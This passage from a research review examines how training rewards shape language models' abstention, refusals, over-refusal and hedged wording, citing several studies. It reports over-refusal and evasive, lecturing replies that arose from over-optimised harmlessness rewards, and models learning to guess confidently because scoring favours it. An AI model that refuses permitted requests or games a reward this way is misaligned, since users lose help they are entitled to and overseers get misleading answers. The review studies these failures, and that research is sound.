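They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by, for example, removing or blurring a key fact. For these problems, the models earned a reward only for answering "I don't know". Abstention on the unanswerable word problems rose to about 80% or more in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, reached only 4% and didn't learn to abstain until at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on answerable mathematics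 mostly fell by 0–5 percentage points.

One of the three successful models, Qwen2.5 7B, was a base model with no assistant fine-tuning. Its training is the closest any of these studies comes to teaching abstention without demonstrations, although the prompt supplied the wording for abstaining and the model already used it occasionally. The model took 100–150 training steps to level off, whereas the two instruction-tuned models often needed fewer than 50.

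However, the models mostly learned to spot flawed questions. A model that abstained on a sound problem received no reward, even if it couldn't solve the problem, so this reward did not teach it to admit ignorance. Abstention also generalised to factual questions that nobody can answer, reaching 94% in the base model and 99% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recognise the limits of their knowledge, but they didn't test answerable factual questions, so the models may simply have started declining most questions outside mathematics.

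Tests can create the same incentive to guess as training rewards. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing instead of abstaining raises its average score from 60 to 64, but also raises its average number of wrong answers from 0 to 36. Wei and colleagues credit *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, with the argument that scoring by accuracy always favours guessing.

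Their own test of two 2025 OpenAI models fits that account. Across the four question sets, o3 abstained on under 1% of questions and got 33% wrong, while GPT-5 abstained on about 7% and got 28% wrong. Llama 3.3 70B with the three-way reward abstained on 28% and got 21% wrong, but it also gave fewer correct answers than either OpenAI model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites large evaluations in which language models still abstained poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, and fine-tuning sometimes made them worse.

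### How much reinforcement learning itself contributes

With the same algorithm and the same starting model, Wei and colleagues got no abstentions from one reward and 48.5% from another. The reward therefore matters more than the use of reinforcement learning. It is harder to judge whether reinforcement learning does better than SFT given the same information, because the supervised labels used a very different threshold for abstaining. Wei and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" only when all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If the model got a question right once in 20 attempts, the supervised data trained it to answer, while the three-way reward favoured abstaining.

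The SFT runs also trained the model on answers without reasoning, which greatly lowered its accuracy. On GSM8K, SFT on correct answers cut Llama's accuracy from 83% to 16%. Rejection sampling avoided this problem by using the model's own reasoning, but it kept the 256-sample rule and hardly changed the abstention rate. The experiments did not include rejection sampling that chooses "I don't know" whenever fewer than half of the sampled answers are correct. This would take little compute and might close much of the gap.

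Two other results do suggest that sampling from the current model helps. With retrieved documents, DPO on fixed pairs had an average score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of −10.1. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth. Training with the three-way reward scored 25.6. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions that the original model had always got wrong, the score fell to 23.2. They attribute this drop to labels that no longer fitted the model as its knowledge boundary changed, the weakness of supervised labels discussed earlier.

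None of this shows that reinforcement learning can teach abstention to a model that never abstains. Prompts that invite abstention are still common in this research. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses one in its TruthRL comparison to elicit abstention the model is already capable of.

### Abstaining too often

Supervised training seems especially likely to make models abstain too often on new kinds of question. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with "I don't know" labels on factual questions, and it abstained on 91% of GSM8K problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 3% and solved 85%.

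Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way if the grader rejects correct answers. Suppose it accepts only a share q of them, perhaps because it marks "NYC" wrong when the key says "New York City". Under the three-way reward, answering a question that the model gets right with probability p earns 2pq − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the checker accepts only 80% of correct answers (q = 0.8), the probability of being correct above which a model should answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. If q is 0.5 or below, answering never earns more expected reward than abstaining. Missed correct answers therefore push a model towards abstaining. Labellers who miss errors have the opposite effect and encourage guessing.

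Something like this probably happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. GRPO does little to move a model out of that state, because a group of answers that are all "I don't know" produces no update.

Even with a good judge, the three-way reward can lead a model to abstain very often. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, Qwen2.5 7B without documents got 8% right and 77% wrong before training. After training, it got 4% right and 5% wrong and abstained on the other 91%. Its score, correct answers minus wrong ones, rose from −68.8 to −1.7, slightly below the 0 it would have earned by answering "I don't know" to every question.

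## Refusals of harmful requests

A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every request, just as it can avoid giving wrong answers by abstaining from every question. Anthropic ran into the problem of excessive refusal in 2022, when it trained an assistant almost entirely by reinforcement learning.

### Refusals without human demonstrations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used no human-written demonstrations in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They prepared their starting models by context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with one. The prompt consisted of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and ran to 4,600 words in an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Bai and colleagues regard this step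 as closer to prompting than to SFT. But a model that imitates a harmless assistant may well learn some refusals, and base models already refuse some harmful requests. The starting models could therefore almost certainly produce refusals, even though no contractor had demonstrated one.

The harmlessness data came from crowdworkers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the *more* harmful one, and the preference model learned to favour the other. Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 of these comparisons and mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful.

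Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation for harmlessness. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. A line like "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score on any harmful request, so the policy only has to recognise such requests to score well. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. With β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 points higher than another answer would multiply an answer's odds relative to it by about 22,000 at the exact optimum.

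The comparisons also provided little guidance on better ways to decline. Crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful answer, so conversations tended to get worse and later turns rarely included a thoughtful response. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain the harm and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but the preference model was trained on almost no examples of this. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the excessive caution but could not supply those examples.

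Later that year, the same group also dropped context distillation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained baseline models by reinforcement learning directly from pre-trained models, using the older human comparisons. This probably comes closest to learning refusals from a reward model alone. The resulting models were often evasive, and the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness.

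The evidence that evasion grew during training is indirect. The comparison model's automatic harmfulness rating improved during training, but its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers fell in the later stages. The crowdworkers were now told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless, so Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive. Counting refusals at successive points in training would have tested this more directly.

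### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's remedy was to replace the human judgements of harm with a short list of written principles, which a language model applied. The procedure works like this:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The developers ask the model to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random. It points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
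3. The model rewrites the answer, now advising against the hack and giving the reasons. It goes through four rounds of criticism and revision.
4. The developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model judges which better follows a randomly chosen principle.
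6. The developers train a preference model on these judgements and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning against it.

The fourth step supplies demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning began, the model trained on some 730,000 revised answers, four for each of about 183,000 harmful prompts. Many of these answers were presumably refusals with explanations. Bai and colleagues included this stage partly so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration, since the model would already produce the behaviour they wanted more often.

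Crowdworkers rated the model with supervised training alone as less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness comparisons. Reinforcement learning then made it less harmful than either. It was also "virtually never evasive". The new preference labels alone may not explain that, because the model trained on human comparisons had started from a plain pre-trained model, without the explained refusals. A third run, using the new preference model but starting from the plain pre-trained model, would have shown whether the labels were enough.

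Too much training against the new preference model made the policy harsh towards users or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The developers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies. In the version where the judging model reasoned before choosing, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%, because the policy learned more extreme responses without this limit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4, while a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6.

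### Scoring the parts of a refusal

OpenAI wrote more specific rules and described an early version in its GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023). During PPO, a GPT-4 classifier used a written rubric to sort the policy's answers into categories, such as a refusal in the desired style. The result served as an additional reward.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave a fuller account. They broke good and bad answers down into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of an answer, and the total reward is

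$$R = r + \sum_i w_i \varphi_i,$$

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To fit the weights w, Mu and colleagues generated answers of known quality and penalised the formula whenever a better answer failed to beat a worse one by at least a point.

Suppose a user asks for malware. Invented weights of +0.5 for an apology, +1 for stating an inability to help, −1 for judging the user and −2.5 for disallowed content would give:

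| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware | 2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| A refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A refusal that lectures the user gets a higher reward than a response that supplies malware, so the policy is rewarded for partial progress toward a brief refusal. Under the rules for other requests, a user who mentions self-harm should get an empathetic reply, and refusing a harmless request lowers the reward.

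Rules of this kind are easier to correct than thousands of human rankings. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is of little use to people in other countries. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the grader can adapt to new rules and policies. However, the grader has to be a capable model. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time on average, and the smallest only 44%.

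Researchers from the team then compared three large models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety data added | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rule-based model because their combined score gives equal weight to avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding over-refusal. A developer more worried about unsafe answers might prefer the model trained on human safety data. On 790 real user requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, that model gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model.

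### From refusal to safe completion

By 2025, OpenAI was moving away from treating safety as a choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered in full when asked for technical specifications for igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the same request began "Tell me how to".

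Their alternative judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model reads the safety policy and writes demonstrations of three kinds of response. It can answer directly, give only safe, high-level information, or refuse while offering an explanation and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is

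$$r = h \cdot s.$$

For example, a detailed and dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets the same. A high-level answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours it over both. Helpfulness here includes explaining a refusal well and suggesting an alternative.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. On clearly malicious prompts, an automatic grader scored that model's safe answers, on average, more than one point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's on a four-point scale. But the grader's rubric gave a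 bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, which favours safe completions. The safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity.

Yuan and colleagues write that supervised training "instills" safe completion and that reinforcement learning refines it. The main change from OpenAI's previous method is in the reinforcement learning reward, but the controlled comparison changes both stages together, so it can't show how much of the new behaviour came from each stage.

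OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and other developers seem to have moved in a similar direction. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 adversarial prompts to successive models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright much less often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that uses both supervised and preference training to teach models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

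### How often models refuse harmless requests

Fewer refusals of adversarial prompts don't necessarily mean fewer refusals of harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance separately in 21 open-weight models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones:

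| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The correlation between the two rates was about zero (−0.03) across all 21 models. Qwen2.5 did well on both and Airavata badly on both, so safer models do not necessarily over-refuse more. A single developer adjusting one model may still face a trade-off, as Mu and colleagues did. The study's models are well behind the current frontier, and another language model judged their answers.

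### Why models over-refuse

Over-refusal could start in the reward model, if it scores refusals highly whenever a request contains alarming words. It could also start in the policy, if training includes too few harmless requests that look harmful and the policy extends its refusals to them.

Finished models seem to react to surface features. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 9% of harmless prompts on a hate-speech benchmark, but 16% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had said only that they were proud to be Jewish. Both explanations predict this, so one has to look at the rewards to tell them apart.

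At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues found that after the first PPO run on human safety data, the model refused every harmless request in their evaluation set. Annotators had been told to collect varied answers, but not how often to include a bad refusal of a harmless request, so the comparisons accidentally contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. A reward model that scored answers only by whether they were refusals, regardless of the request, would prefer refusals 75% of the time, which corresponds to scoring them 1.1 points higher. The actual reward model had learned more than that, but it still scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training comparisons.

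Mu and colleagues added more bad refusals to the comparisons, and the next model no longer refused everything, but a medium-sized version still refused about a quarter of harmless requests. They then added the rule-based reward to the same reward model, leaving the demonstrations and the training prompts unchanged, and over-refusal fell to about 8%. A shortage of harmless prompts in reinforcement learning can't explain that drop, so much of the problem was in the reward. More capable graders also reduced over-refusal.

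Mu and colleagues varied the share of the policy's training prompts that it should refuse rather than answer, and found a clear trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal.

Over-refusal can even arise with no reward model. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied supervised safety training of Llama 2 7B Chat, in which every harmless lookalike had a correct, helpful answer. Let m be the log-probability of refusing a lookalike minus that of answering it helpfully. A small training step on harmful examples changes m by approximately

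$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g \rangle,$$

where η is the learning rate and ḡ is the combined gradient from the harmful examples. The other two are the gradients that would train the model to refuse the lookalike or to help with it. Chen and colleagues found that ḡ was more similar to the gradient for refusing. Each step on harmful examples therefore tends to make the model refuse lookalikes as well. The gradients from harmful examples also point in similar directions and add up, while those from lookalikes are more scattered.

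Reinforcement learning could run into the same difficulty, since its updates also raise and lower log-probabilities, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. Reward models are also trained by gradient descent, and may score harmless lookalikes as if they were harmful requests for a similar reason. The two explanations therefore probably overlap. In the OpenAI case, the reward model overvalued refusals because its training data had too few harmless requests for contrast.

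### New behaviour or a moved boundary

Mu and colleagues also ran something close to the clean test described earlier. They applied rule-based rewards to a medium-sized model whose demonstrations contained no safety data, and compared it with models that had trained on ideal answers to safety-related prompts. The results are in an appendix table where two column headings appear to have changed places. Read in the way that matches their written description, they are:

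| Safety demonstrations | Reinforcement learning reward | Refusals in the ideal style | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.0% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| No | Helpfulness only | 0.0% | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| No | Helpfulness and rules | 61.7% | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Yes | None | 56.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Yes | Helpfulness only | 0.0% | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Yes | Helpfulness and rules | 76.7% | 5.5% | 6.3% |

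The third row is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a form of refusal that the demonstrations lacked. The ideal style, which is only a brief apology and a statement of inability, rose from 0.0% to 61.7% of answers to requests that called for it. But the model could probably already apologise and refuse. A larger model trained only on helpfulness data did both when asked how to make a bomb, then lectured the user. The rules gave partial credit, so training could reach the ideal style in stages. The evaluation used the same kinds of statements as the reward, so it may somewhat overstate the improvement.

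Training without demonstrations also raised over-refusal of harmless requests from 2.7% to 11.2%. With demonstrations first, it was 6.3%. Schulman had expected demonstrations to teach the forms and reinforcement learning to teach the boundaries, but here demonstrations helped teach the boundary too, probably because they included helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The fifth row shows that reinforcement learning can easily undo a demonstrated style. The share of relevant answers with the ideal form fell from 56.2% after supervised training to zero after PPO against a reward model that scored only helpfulness, although unsafe answers hardly became more common. PPO apparently removed the demonstrated wording but left much of the model's caution intact.

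Refusing is therefore mostly an existing behaviour, and training changes which requests the model refuses. Reinforcement learning can change this substantially without demonstrations. It can also give refusals a new form when the reward describes that form in enough detail. Explained refusals and partial answers are more plausibly new behaviours, but in both Constitutional AI and safe completion, the developers demonstrated them before reinforcement learning began.

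## Caveats and hedged wording

A caveat qualifies an answer without withholding it. The same words can be useful in one answer and pointless in another, depending on what prompted them:

- *Doubt caveats* track the model's own doubt. "Probably in the second half of the nineteenth century, but I'm not sure of the year" suits a model that doesn't know when the Harrowmere school opened. A model that knows should just say 1861.
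- *Risk caveats* track a danger to the reader. An answer that gives the correct daily limit for paracetamol should still warn that exceeding it can damage the liver, even if the model is certain of both facts.
- *Habitual caveats* track neither. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The pumpkin would almost certainly explode.

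### Preference training can teach hedging or remove it

InstructGPT's developers gave the pumpkin answer as an example of the model's tendency to hedge too much on simple questions. They suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Labellers may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They picked the examples by hand and didn't report how many hedges appeared before and after reinforcement learning. Their published excerpt of the labelling instructions doesn't help much either, because it comes from the final evaluations rather than the collection of training data. It doesn't mention humility, and it instructs labellers that a question with a false premise should be corrected rather than answered with a statement that the matter is unclear.

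By 2023, preference training seemed to have the opposite effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) divided expressions of confidence into weakeners, such as "I think it's", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's". It compared a base model, a supervised model and an RLHF model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using prompts that encouraged such expressions. The base and supervised models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed broadly the same change from its base to its chat versions, although the smallest chat model still used more weakeners than strengtheners.

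To look for the cause, they had an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened statements would mean raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The comparisons used to train that reward model were much less one-sided. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters did not particularly favour certainty either. The raters' mild dislike of weakeners had apparently become a heavy penalty in the reward model, though part of the difference may be due to testing the model on very short replies.

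In a user study by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with strengtheners. Penalising weakeners is therefore enough to make a model sound certain, even if it uses no strengtheners. Raters are probably not the only cause of this confident wording. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also discusses biases in pre-training text and fine-tuning data.

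When AI judges replace human raters, the preference can reverse in favour of hedging. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a set of answers about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on pairs with such labels, LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, used 2.3 times as many hedges as before. On one benchmark, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 77% to 100%, so readers could no longer use the mere presence of a hedge to distinguish one answer from another.

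Liang and colleagues also edited 96 answers to sound more tentative without changing their claims, and three recent AI judges all scored the edited versions higher. The edits added an opening phrase and a sentence of filler as well, so the hedges may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers relabelled pairs by how well each answer matched the image, preferred and rejected answers hedged about equally, which suggests that the judge had rewarded hedging itself. The experiment used DPO, so it shows what a model can learn from the labels but not what reinforcement learning adds.

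A reward model can also learn to favour hedging by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on harmful training data in which the chosen answers in the control set happened to contain more hedging. After the reward model was trained on that set, the correlation between its preference for an answer and that answer's extra hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

### When a hedge earns more reward

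Suppose a model has settled on an answer that is right with probability p, and only has to choose between stating it plainly and hedging it. Let k be the number of points a correct answer loses when the model hedges it, and m the number a wrong answer gains. Hedging has the higher expected reward when

$$(1-p)\,m > p\,k.$$

If both are positive, the model should hedge whenever p is below m/(m + k). With k = 1 and m = 3, it should hedge any answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right. If hedging costs points on wrong answers as well as correct ones, the plain statement always scores higher. If hedging gains points on both, the hedge always scores higher, and training produces habitual caveats. The OpenAssistant scores are close to always favouring plain statements, and the AI judges' labels lean towards always favouring hedges.

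Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured these preferences in five reward models. Four were recent, three of them from the developer Skywork, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. They used four sets of questions covering school mathematics, academic subjects, factual knowledge and a mix of other tasks. They hedged an answer by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of it.

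Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable at the task should give

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

This ranking means that neither k nor m is negative. It also puts a hedged correct answer above any wrong one.

The five reward models usually gave a direct wrong answer a higher score than the same wrong answer with a hedge. The hedged version scored higher more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. On school mathematics, the Skywork model based on Llama scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases.

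Hedging the correct answer also lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues define accuracy as the share of cases in which a reward model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one. On school mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A policy trained against that model would usually get a higher reward on these problems for a confident wrong answer than for a hedged correct one.

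### Removing the penalty from a reward model

The remedy that Fein and colleagues propose changes the reward model without retraining it. It works on the vector h, the long list of numbers that the last layer converts into a score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct versions of the same answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. For each new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along p before the last layer computes the score:

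$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, suppose h has two numbers, the first representing hedging, and the last layer multiplies the first by −2 and adds the second. A direct answer with h = (0, 4) scores 4, and its hedged version with h = (3, 4) scores −2. The remedy sets the first number to zero, so both versions score 4.

The table shows the effect on each reward model. The middle column is a simple average over the four question sets:

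| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer, before → after | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% → 60% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% → 64% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% → 60% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 26% → 70% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
| OpenAssistant | 34% → 46% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |

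The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. But these models preferred the hedged wrong answer in 46–70% of cases, whereas an ideal reward model would do so nearly every time. The remedy mostly removed a penalty for hedging and did much less to reward hedging in the right places.

Fein and colleagues found that the remaining preferences varied usefully with whether a reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. Where the ranking was correct, every reward model now scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 56–77% of cases, depending on the question set. Where the ranking was wrong, the hedged version scored higher more often in 18 of the 20 combinations. Before the remedy, the direct version had usually scored higher in both situations.

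A reward model with this pattern scores hedges higher when its own judgement is likely to be wrong. This is much better than penalising hedges everywhere, but, as with abstention, the score depends on the reward model's knowledge rather than the policy's.

The researchers also tested only one hedging phrase and trained no policy. They checked the remedy on RewardBench 2, where it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. On a ten-point scale of expressed uncertainty, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 on average and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction therefore captures more than the one phrase, but its effect on ordinary answers is modest.

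### Telling an informative hedge from a habitual one

To check whether a model's hedges carry information, compare its error rates with and without them:

$$G = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedged}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{not hedged})$$

If a model hedges purely out of habit, G is about zero. G increases the more closely hedges track mistakes. The test needs enough hedged and unhedged answers, so it doesn't work for a model that hedges everything.

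Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, made this comparison for five open-weight chat models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Nobody asked the models to state their confidence, so any hedges were spontaneous. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so G is about 24 percentage points.

The hedges therefore gave some indication of which answers were wrong, but the models used them too rarely to be much help. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. A reader who took one wrong and one correct answer at random and picked the less certain-sounding one as the mistake would be right about 56% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss, compared with 50% for guessing.

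Even a large G could reflect a visible cue, such as an obscure topic, instead of the model's own ignorance. A stricter test keeps the question the same and changes how much information the model gets. Sadi and colleagues asked each of their 142 questions twice, once in full and once without its subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

In about a third of the incomplete cases, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. In the rest they guessed, and 52.0% of their attempted answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged their wrong answers at similar rates, 27.3% for incomplete questions and 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or the subject the model had assumed.

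The system prompt's instruction to give accurate and concise answers may have discouraged hedging. The study covered only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training weakened the link between hedges and errors or whether the link was weak all along. Measuring G after each training stage of an open model such as Olmo 3 would help settle this. The 2024 study compared how often models hedged at different stages, but pooled its error rates across models. In the pooled results, answers with weakeners were wrong 68% of the time and answers with strengtheners 47%, so hedges were already somewhat informative.

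Other researchers compare a model's wording with its consistency instead of its accuracy. They sample several answers to the same question and check whether the model sounds less decisive when the answers conflict. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains the usual score, on which 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency, for instance because the model hedges at random or never hedges. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

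The two measures can give different results. If a model answers "1874" every time someone asks about Harrowmere, giving that answer without a hedge matches its consistency perfectly, even though the answer is wrong. Consistency is the better measure of whether a model expresses its uncertainty, while G is closer to what a reader needs.

A model could also give hedges its own meanings and use them consistently, with "likely" marking more doubt than "possibly". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets and found that they did not use their own phrases consistently. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that expressions of "performed" hesitancy were about twice as dense in text by language models as in text by human experts or non-experts. Models can therefore hedge too much overall and still fail to hedge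 their mistakes.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated under ordinary prompts, and that explicit prompting or supervised fine-tuning improves their calibration.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning only to train a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence score. A separate language model then rewrote the answers with hedges that matched the scores. They split the work this way partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few repeated phrases, and the usual faithfulness scores don't penalise repetition. Their method may produce informative hedges, but the trained policy doesn't choose the wording.

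### Warnings about risk

The relevant comparison for risk caveats is between dangerous and harmless questions, or between readers who need the warning and readers who don't. Error rates are the wrong test because a warning about mixing bleach and ammonia is just as useful when the answer is certain.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted disclaimers saying that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in the sample, to 0.97% in 2025.

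In a parallel test with medical images, disclaimers were more common on high-risk images, such as X-rays showing pneumonia, than on low-risk ones, as they should be. In the text answers, disclaimers matched risk less closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous. It seems to have learned that certain topics call for a disclaimer.

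Sharma and colleagues could not establish what caused the decline in disclaimers, because developers don't publish enough about how they train their models. Reward models may have penalised caveats, or developers may have deliberately reduced them. Models that were more accurate at diagnosis from images also gave fewer disclaimers, so growing confidence may have contributed.

The count excluded advice to see a doctor, which remains common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and found that 85% included advice to consult a professional, while only 11% included a statement that the model was not qualified. The models adjusted the advice to the reader, giving it in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but 66% of answers to clinicians, who presumably need it less.

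Use of the "not qualified" disclaimer varied much more from model to model. Twenty-one models included it in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. Differences that large probably reflect how developers trained their models more than the danger to the user.

Sadi and colleagues found that their models made no such adjustment for experts when giving general safety warnings. The models warned 90.8% of anonymous users, 94.4% of those who said they were physicians and 89.6% of those who said they were researchers. All 50 questions involved a real hazard, though, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would have looked just as careful.

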